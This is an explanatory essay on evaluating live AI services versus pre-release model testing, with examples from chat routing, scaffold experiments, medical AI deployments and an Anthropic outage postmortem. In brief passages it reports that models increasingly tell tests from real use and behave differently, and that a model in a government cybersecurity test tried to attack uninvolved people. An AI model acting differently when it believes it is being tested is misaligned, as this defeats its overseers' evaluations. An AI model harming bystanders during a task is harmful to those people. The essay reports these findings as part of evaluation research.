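# Evaluating AI services in use compared with testing AI models before release

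## What is an AI service, and when is it evaluated?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a trained network whose weights, a very large set of numbers, turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Almost everyone who uses a model does so through an AI service, which combines the model with the instructions, stored information, tools, safety filters, interface and computers that a company puts around it. The company can change any of these from one day to the next. Much AI testing examines models before release. The evaluation of services in use is newer and less settled, and people may use terms such as "monitoring" to mean different things.

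### One request through a chat service

When someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets, the model that answers depends on their plan, the "thinking level" they pick and how much they have already used, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In late 2026, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its family. Subscribers who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and, on plans that include it, the stronger GPT-6 Astra at the top level. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT automatically switches customers to GPT-5.6 when they use up the week's allowance of the top model, so a customer who asks the same question on Monday and Friday may get answers from two different models.

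The rules for this choice change too. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* described an automatic router that picked a fast model or a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and difficulty. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. OpenAI says that on the Plus and Pro plans today, the Instant setting does not raise the thinking level for a hard question, even if the user asks for harder thinking.

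Some services also route requests by subject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers (small separate models that label text) to detect risky biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and sends them to Opus 5, which has less biological skill. The ibuprofen question would presumably still reach Fable 5. But Anthropic advises against using the Fable models for professional biology and drug development, because the classifiers also flag a large fraction of legitimate work.

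Next, the service assembles the text that the model will receive. This text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites one published by the Chinese company DeepSeek that tells the model to keep harmful, biased and illegal content out of its answers. The service may add memory, which consists of facts kept from earlier conversations. For example, a user's remark last month about kidney trouble could change what a good answer about ibuprofen is. The service may also use retrieval to add passages from a document collection. If the assembled text grows too long, software has to cut or summarise it.

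How the surrounding software handles a model's earlier work can greatly affect its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 98.6% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

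The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. In the standard method the serving software turns the scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

and draws one token at random according to them. T, the temperature, is a setting and no part of the weights. If only two tokens were in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the likelier one would come up 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. Because of the draw, two people who send identical text can get different advice.

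While working on an answer, the model may call a tool such as web search, whose results depend on what is online that day. Filters may check the finished text and block it. The interface also determines what the user sees. ChatGPT, for example, can now mix text with visuals and interactive elements, and can start showing an answer before the model has finished it. Users who stop reading early may miss a warning at the end.

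The scaffold is everything that the company puts around the model in this chain, from system prompt to interface. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) models the behaviour B of a system in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold, and C is the context, meaning who the users are, what task they bring, and who oversees the result. An AI service consists of M, S and the computers that run them. C affects the service's behaviour but is not part of the service.

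One model can therefore be part of several services. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both use the same underlying model, but that Anthropic had lifted some safeguards for the second group.

Responsibility for the parts of an AI service is often split between a provider, which develops and serves the model, and a deployer, which uses it in a product or a workplace. Raman and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company that deploys a customer-service assistant running on models provided by OpenAI. OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT.

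### Before release, after release, and in between

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before a model or an update reaches its intended users. The usual tests are of four kinds:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows a comparison between models.
- In red teaming, people or other models attack the system and try to draw harmful behaviour out of it.
- Safety evaluations measure whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and whether it refuses or misbehaves in risky situations.
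- In an expert trial, people who know the field, such as doctors or lawyers, work with the system or judge its answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, gives an example of such tests. OpenAI used difficult conversations modelled on real traffic, attacks generated by other models, and outside testers. It ran its main content-safety tests without the finished product's safeguards to check the model's own behaviour, which is useful to know but is not the same as how ChatGPT behaves.

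The terms for checking a service after release are easy to confuse. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chat service for questions like the one about ibuprofen. It records how many seconds each answer takes. This is monitoring, which means collecting measurements from a service in operation, whether or not anybody then judges them. The chain also has a pharmacist read two hundred answers from production traffic, the real requests and responses of the live service. The pharmacist acts as a grader, marking each answer acceptable or not under a fixed instruction, and the chain has decided beforehand that 98 in 100 must pass. This is post-deployment evaluation, because the chain compares evidence from actual use with a stated criterion. If the chain repeats this every week, and again whenever it changes the prompt or the model, it is doing continuous evaluation.

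Continuous evaluation can include tests that run only at certain times. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging whole AI systems, distinguishes between reviews on fixed dates, constant monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessments triggered by events. *R-BED* labels this scheme a proposal, but the distinction is useful because a weekly sample of answers and a full repeat of the red teaming differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish.

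Testing before release and evaluation in use can overlap, because companies test updates on their own customers. In a canary release, a company sends an update to a small share of traffic first, so that it can find faults before everyone receives the update. In an A/B test, it assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations first and announced that ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would follow within days. Whatever OpenAI learned in the meantime came after release for the first organisations but before release for those subscribers.

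Pre-release testing can also draw on real use. Some benchmarks use real conversations, as in the Astra tests, and a new system can run in "shadow mode", working on real cases while nobody acts on its output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends something close to shadow mode for medical software, because it tests a feature under realistic conditions without risk to patients. Raman and colleagues call the two stages a continuum, but they list each method under one stage in their table, with A/B tests after deployment. That seems right, and canary releases belong there too, because with either method any faulty answers reach real users.

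### NIST's definition and its six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", so canary releases and A/B tests count as post-deployment. The paper uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement in that period, including evaluation, which is broader than the sense given above. It limits the term to measurements of the system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes measurements of the wider economy or of how far AI has spread.

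Within those limits they distinguish six categories. Remarks by the practitioners whom NIST consulted suggested several of the example measurements here.

| Category | What it asks | An example measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that a grader accepts, against the share at launch |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Seconds until an answer arrives; hours of downtime |
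| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How well staff perform a task with the system's help, month by month |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Number of known attacks that got past the filters |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Share of conversations that break the acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Rate of reported harms in different groups of users |

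The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues admit. A wrong answer about ibuprofen is a failure of function, and whether the user could have noticed the mistake is a matter of human factors. The sixth category fits the definition least well, because effects on human flourishing mostly appear in the wider society, which the definition leaves out.

Different parties hold the data for different rows of the table. In health care, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track whether the system is stable and whether it drifts, meaning that its inputs, its behaviour or the relation between its outputs and good outcomes change over time. Hospitals and other organisations that adopt a professional tool examine whether it is safe in their clinical workflow.

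How NIST compiled the list affects how far readers can rely on it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the reported total is "over 250". Meanwhile, staff reviewed published papers, starting with 23 and ending with 87, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and excerpts from the papers went into the same categories.

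Three language models helped write the first draft of the categories from the abstracts of the early papers, using a prompt that suggested about six would be enough. The staff revised the draft after hearing from the participants, but the number of categories still has little significance. NIST collected what practitioners and researchers said, mostly about obstacles such as weak incentives, scarce staff and poor information sharing. The result is good evidence of what they said, but NIST did not measure how companies monitor their services.

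### From DevOps to language models

Engineers were monitoring software in operation long before AI services. *Automating the Training and Deployment of Models in MLOps* (2024) dates the idea of DevOps to 2008 or 2009. DevOps, a name that joins "development" and "operations", aimed to close the gap between the people who wrote a program and the people who kept it running. It introduced an automated path from development to operations. *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) describes the usual parts of this path: version control, which records every change to the code, and pipelines that build and release the program without manual steps. Teams could release small changes often, test each one automatically, and monitor the running system for problems.

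An ordinary program keeps following the same rules unless someone changes its code, but a trained model can get worse with no code change because its inputs no longer resemble the data it learned from. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists this danger as distribution shift. MLOps, or machine learning operations, extended DevOps to deal with it. Engineers now kept versions of models as well as code, recorded training experiments, monitored how the model performed, and retrained it when performance fell. MLOps has no single agreed definition. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) sorts the existing definitions into eight types, one of which treats MLOps as a culture of collaboration more than a set of tools.

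Generative AI has again changed where development starts. Under MLOps, an organisation often trained its own model from scratch on large amounts of labelled data, whereas under LLMOps, the version for large language models, it usually adapts a model that has already been trained. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) points out that part of the engineering is now enriching the context the model receives when it is used. The organisation therefore needs to monitor the prompt and the document collection too. The model itself often belongs to another company.

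Engineers have expanded the records they keep to match. For an application built on a language model, *Mind the Metrics* (2025) lists prompts, outputs, timings, token counts, user feedback and, where available, intermediate reasoning. *RAGOps* (2025), which covers services that retrieve documents, distinguishes monitoring from observability. Monitoring covers "known unknowns" through measures chosen in advance, while observability means keeping enough records to investigate a failure that nobody had thought to measure.

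The harder change is in knowing which answers were right. A bank that uses a conventional model to flag fraud usually finds out eventually which payments were fraudulent, and can compute how often the model was right. The pharmacy chain has no such record for its answers about ibuprofen. Response times and error messages, which are standard measurements in DevOps, are still easy to collect. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists latency, token throughput and memory use among the figures that such systems record. But *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) judged at the start of 2026 that few organisations had a reliable way to find out whether the answers were good.

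## What can a test of the model not tell us about the service?

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues argued that nobody can infer the alignment of a system in use from tests of the model alone. Alignment here means roughly how well a system's behaviour fits what people want from it. If they are right, a company that cannot easily tell whether its service gives good answers cannot rely on the model's test scores instead. The logic is hard to fault, but how much it matters in practice depends on how far scaffolds and settings change behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

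### The argument

The argument has three premises. The first is that the behaviour B of a system in use depends on the model M, the scaffold S and the context C, or B = f(M, S, C). The second is that S and C can make the same model behave well in one service and badly in another. The third is that S and C vary between services, and a tester who examines only M does not observe them. A test of M alone therefore gives the same result for every service that runs on M, however differently those services behave.

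Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with two assistants that support clinical decisions and run on identical weights. Assistant A passes each question straight to the model and shows its first reply. Assistant B has a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, A answers the question as asked. B points out what information is missing and makes no recommendation until the doctor supplies it. If the model scores 90% on a set of exam questions about drugs, that score is the same for both assistants, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between them.

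Statisticians would say the test does not identify B. Let T = g(M) be any test result that depends on the model alone. If f(M, S_A, C) differs from f(M, S_B, C), no rule that predicts B from T can be right about both assistants, because T is the same for both. Adding more exam questions makes T more precise but does not solve this problem.

The conclusion fails if S and C stay constant or make no difference. A company that tests its finished product with the real system prompt keeps S constant, at least until someone edits the prompt or a server develops a fault. C is harder to keep constant because it includes the users.

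The argument is about what people test, not directly about when they test it. A company can test a whole service before release, and a researcher can run a benchmark on the model alone after it has been on sale for a year. People who cite the argument as a case against pre-release testing in general are claiming more than it supports.

The formula also shows only that model tests are insufficient, not that they are uninformative. B still depends partly on M, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that model tests remain useful for what they measure. If no realistic scaffold or setting moved the share of good answers by more than two points, a model score of 90% would put the service between 88% and 92%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Experiments are needed to find out whether the real figure is two points or fifty, because the formula doesn't specify it.

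### What sixteen benchmarks score

Before running an experiment, Vishwarupe and colleagues checked what existing benchmarks measure. They examined ten influential benchmarks and an eleventh, which tests automatic graders, as a control, and later added five more. They listed eight features of interaction that a benchmark might score, such as whether a system clarifies a vague request, whether the user can steer how it works, and whether it helps the user check the answer. Two trained coders who were not among the authors read the benchmarks' papers and documentation. They scored each feature 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was partly there and 2 if the benchmark explicitly measured it, and had to support every score above zero with a quotation.

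Sixteen benchmarks and eight features make 128 scores, and the coders agreed on 120 of them. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of scores on which the coders agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Here p_o is 94% and κ is 0.87, which implies a p_e of about half. Chance agreement is that high because most of the scores are zeros.

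None of the sixteen benchmarks scored whether an output helps the user check it, for instance by signalling uncertainty or citing a source. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, got even partial credit for letting users steer. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real chats, but it still scores a single reply against a checklist.

The "none of sixteen" result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because one coder gave HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, partial credit for helping users to check answers. The other gave it zero, and the rule for borderline cases favoured the lower score. Vishwarupe and colleagues also took their eight features from research on how people interact with computers, and they concede that a different starting point would have produced a different audit. Still, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*,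 most of whose authors work at Google, supports the general pattern. It cites a review of more than 760 papers evaluating language models, which found a heavy emphasis on accuracy and too little measurement of safety and usefulness. Neither finding rules out that companies test these things privately.

### The same prompts on three models

The experiment held each of three models fixed and changed only the system prompt. Each model was given fifteen medical, legal and technical questions under each of four prompts, which produced 60 transcripts per model and 180 in all. Twelve of the questions left out something important, and three were complete, to check whether the models would ask for details they already had. The coders scored three of the eight features without knowing which prompt had produced which transcript. The averages below are scores out of 2 for helping the user to check the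 answer, on the twelve incomplete questions.

| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude's scores to the maximum on all twelve questions but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama's average was highest with no special instructions, although the differences between its four averages were not statistically significant. A company that switches models therefore cannot assume that its old prompt will work on the new one.

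Vishwarupe and colleagues include a sample conversation about lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, in which GPT-4o gives its confidence level, its assumptions and the blood test that would settle the question. They label it as an illustration from outside the blinded test. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 in that test with the same kind of prompt, so the sample is far from typical.

A scaffold can raise a model's score as well as lower it, and Claude's rose from 0.42 to 2.00. One of the paper's own rules is that evidence from a lower level, such as a model test, gives only an upper bound for claims about a system in use. If that means that a service can do no better than its model does in a plain test, Claude's result refutes it.

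This is a small study. Each model answered each question once per prompt, and the scaffold was only a system prompt, with no tools, memory or retrieval. After the first round of scoring, the coders met to tighten the rules and then scored everything again. No real users took part, so the study varied S but not C.

### How much difference does a scaffold make?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, but it gives the argument less support than one might expect. Gringras registered the design in advance, then ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models. The questions came from four safety benchmarks, on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, adds written reasoning steps. The second has several agents work on the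 answer. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into parts, gives them to separate "workers" and combines their results.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the first two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set beforehand for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more failure in every 14 answers. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. This gap is less surprising given how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. On the sycophancy questions, for example, only about a third of direct answers passed.

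Averaged across models, then, a direct test came close for these two common scaffolds. But individual models could differ greatly from the average. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who knew only the direct scores and the average effect would have badly misjudged both models. Gringras concludes that testers have to examine each configuration separately. That seems right, though it would be expensive for a company with a dozen products that changes models every month.

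Map-reduce did harm because it usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the workers treated it as an open question. The form of a question can affect scores considerably. One model scored 90% on bias questions with answer options and 99% on the same questions without them. In a follow-up experiment, changing the form moved scores up or down by roughly 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since software picked out the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open ones.

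A model can't be tested entirely alone, because it produces nothing until someone gives it a prompt and settings. Every benchmark score is therefore f(M, S₀, C₀), where M is the model, S₀ is a plain scaffold and C₀ is an artificial context. In practice, the score's relevance to a service depends on how closely S₀ and C₀ match the service's own scaffold and context. A multiple-choice test may differ greatly from a chat service even before anyone adds tools or memory.

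Two cautions apply to these numbers. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work. The four benchmarks also cover fairly mild failures, so they don't measure how scaffolds affect, say, a model's willingness to help with a cyberattack.

### Don't companies measure their live services already?

Large companies can measure their services directly, without relying on tests of the model, by using A/B tests and telemetry, the automatic records of what users do. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that clicks, response times, returning users and completed tasks show only whether the service meets the company's goals. These measures do not show whether users could check what they were reading, or who had to notice and repair the mistakes.

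Telemetry that records little about the answers themselves can count a user as a success when they get a wrong answer about ibuprofen, believe it and leave satisfied. But a pharmacy chain whose pharmacist reads a sample of real answers can also have the pharmacist mark whether each one tells the customer how to check it. The paper more or less concedes this, and agrees that the field should standardise what practitioners already do. It proposes a short form on which anyone who makes a claim about alignment would state the scaffold, the context and the evidence, with "not measured" as an acceptable entry.

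Defenders of benchmarks also object that only model tests are cheap and uniform enough to compare one laboratory's models with another's. Evaluators can address this by agreeing on a few standard scaffolds and testing every model inside them. That would help with S but do little for C, because hospitals and patients would still differ.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Some of the best evidence on context comes from medicine, partly because medical researchers study tools where people use them. With chatbots, the difficulty can lie with the users. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, describes a study that found a communication gap between the public and the models. The two best-known cases are older and involve simpler systems, one that analyzes photographs and one that calculates a risk score.

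Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In Thailand, nurses screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches to an eye specialist, who replied within one or two weeks. Google had developed a deep-learning system that could read a photograph on the spot. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

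The system had even done well on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. But these were all "gradable" photographs, clear enough for someone to judge.

Beede and colleagues spent eight months visiting 11 clinics, where they watched the screening and interviewed nurses. The system rejected any photograph below a set quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected photograph were told they would have to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each photograph for processing. One nurse said the slow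 internet connection let them screen only 10 patients in the first two hours, while people had been waiting since six in the morning.

If a system rejects 20% of photographs and reads 90% of the rest correctly, it reads 72% of all photographs correctly (0.8 × 0.9). A test on gradable photographs measures the accuracy but not the rejection rate, which depends on the quality threshold, the lighting and how rushed the nurse is.

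Observation and interviews are good for finding obstacles like these, but they cannot show how often the system misread the photographs it accepted. A separate study in the same clinics examined that. The visits did lead to a fix that required no change to the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team had specialists review rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. Nurses also saw benefits in the system, including the chance to back up their own judgement in front of doctors who tended to dismiss it.

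Later results for the model were more favorable. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a subsequent study of live screening, judged that the data supported the system's robustness and that the important open questions were about the delivery of care. By the time Google published *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the system had screened more than 200,000 patients. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that in live use, as in an earlier test on stored images, Google's breast-screening model found more cancers than the first human reader, with a statistically equivalent rate of correct all-clears. Evaluators therefore need to check whether results differ between laboratory and clinic rather than assume that they do.

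### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

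They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below what the company had reported. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) also gives the figures that mattered on the wards. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

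Epic and the researchers had measured different things, so the shortfall cannot all be put down to the move from Epic's tests to a real hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. They disagreed about the definition of sepsis, which Epic had based on billing codes. The researchers thought these codes too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients.

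*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence about context five years later. It covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, and used one definition of sepsis throughout. The hospitals had just switched to Epic's second model but kept the first running silently. The first model had static coefficients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026), so M was the same at every site. Its AUC still ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. Earlier outside studies had found a wider range, from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

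The second model did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The variation between sites is weaker evidence about context, because each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the weights differed. Even so, Wong, Currey and colleagues pointed to likely causes in the hospitals themselves. The model did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worst at the two sites made up only of large specialist centres, whose patients are more complicated. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37.

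The share of patients who have sepsis also matters by itself. Let s be the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, q the share of other patients that it correctly leaves alone, and p the share of all patients who have sepsis. Then the share of flagged patients who really have it is

sp / (sp + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

In Michigan, sensitivity (s) was 0.60, specificity (q) was 0.83 and 4.1% of patients had sepsis (p), so 13% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. If s and q stayed the same in a hospital where only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, that figure would fall to 6%. The Ohio site had that lower share of sepsis patients, but its figure was 20% because the model flagged a much smaller share of the patients without sepsis. A hospital manager could not have worked out either site's figure from the AUC that Epic reported.

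As with the ungradable photographs, the model could not reliably score some cases. The second model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

Yet Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second model at three sites, all within the range that the outside researchers found, so its own testing was not misleading. The researchers still advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients, which seems sensible because the range is so wide. Epic told them that 731 hospitals were using the second model in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

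### What testing before release does better

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" between results before release and real-world performance. It gives three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and no set of tests can anticipate every way a system may fail. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can change how they behave.

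One of their examples shows that benchmarks can miss changes in M itself, as well as the effects of scaffolds and settings. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which altered the models' weights. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Evidence from live use still cannot replace testing before release, because a company can only collect it by exposing people to the service. That is tolerable when a mistake is small and the company can correct it, but unacceptable when the harm would be large and permanent. For example, it would have been unreasonable to wait for evidence from live use on whether new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards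 to new models before release because tests could not rule out this risk.

The argument from B = f(M, S, C) also has less force for dangers of this kind. The tester wants to know what the model could do in the worst case, with whatever scaffold a determined attacker might build, rather than how one pharmacy's assistant usually behaves. Testers can get closer to an answer by trying many scaffolds and keeping the most dangerous result, although they can never try them all. Such tests carry risks of their own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British government cybersecurity test in which a model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

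Rare failures are another reason to test first. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 from the pharmacy's assistant is dangerous, and that the pharmacist reads 200 randomly chosen answers a week. The chance of finding a dangerous one in a given week is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200, or about 2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the pharmacist would have to read about 30,000 answers. A red team can go straight to the questions that are likely to cause trouble, and can adapt its attacks to the system. But it cannot tell us how often the failure will occur in real use. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove much either, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make.

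Testing before release also makes comparison easier. A company can put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day with the same scaffold, and be fairly confident that any difference comes from the model. The experiments by Vishwarupe and colleagues and by Gringras depended on this kind of control and involved no customers. In a live service, the users and their questions change from week to week. An A/B test accounts for these changes, but it may give half of the users the worse version.

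A live service can also affect the evidence used to evaluate it. The sepsis study counted a patient as a case partly because doctors had ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the alarm look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second model's results, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. They would have preferred to run both models silently and compare them, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients and could not turn them off.

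## Why can a service get worse while its model stays the same?

A hospital that checks a sepsis model on its own patients, or a company that tests its finished chat service, learns how well the system works at the time of the test. Engineers can make that result out of date the next day without changing the model's weights. Anthropic has published two accounts of Claude services getting worse in this way, through server faults in 2025 and changes to the scaffold of its coding tool in 2026. Nobody outside the company can check the traffic figures in these accounts, but the accounts are unusually detailed, and much of what Anthropic admits in them is unflattering.

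### Server faults in August and September 2025

Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers can use it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic wants the answers to be equally good on all of them, so every infrastructure change needs checking many times over. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults got past these checks in August 2025 and overlapped for about a week.

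One was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a new context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From 5 August, its software sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long texts handled short ones badly. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, which happened to send more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

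These percentages understate how bad the service was for some people, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered one message in a conversation, it usually received the follow-up messages too. Suppose that 0.8% of messages are misrouted and that every conversation has 50 messages. If each message were routed independently, about a third of conversations would contain a bad reply, and most of those would contain only one. If the routing were completely sticky, one conversation in 125 would go wrong from start to finish and the rest would be fine. The number of bad replies is the same in both cases, but a customer whose whole conversation went wrong would conclude that Claude had become much worse, while their colleagues would have noticed no change.

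About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

A different fault corrupted the text itself. On 25 August Anthropic installed a bad configuration on the Google chips behind its own service. A shortcut meant to speed up the choice of tokens occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. For example, at a temperature of 1, a token that scores 10 below the most likely one is chosen about once for every 22,000 times that the most likely one is. If an error adds 10 to its score, the two become equally likely. As a result, answers to questions in English could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

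The compiler fault was harder to find. Before drawing each token, Anthropic's servers keep only the most likely candidates, which typically account for 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips and ranking them takes time. Anthropic therefore used a faster method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only near the bottom of the list. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results and drop the most likely token. For example, if someone asked for the capital of France and the method dropped "Paris", the model had to choose from the wrong answers.

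This bug had been there for some time. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally went missing when the temperature was zero. They later traced this to rounding, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, and the two could rank different tokens first. (Probabilities of 0.4003 and 0.3998, for instance, round to the same number in the 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit one.) The engineers installed a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had also been hiding the top-k bug. That bug occurred only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Switching on debugging tools could also make it appear or disappear.

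Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and it releases updates to a small canary group first. These evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray token breaks a line of code and the model then repairs it, the program still passes a benchmark that scores only the finished code. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the change in load balancing, which looked like routine maintenance.

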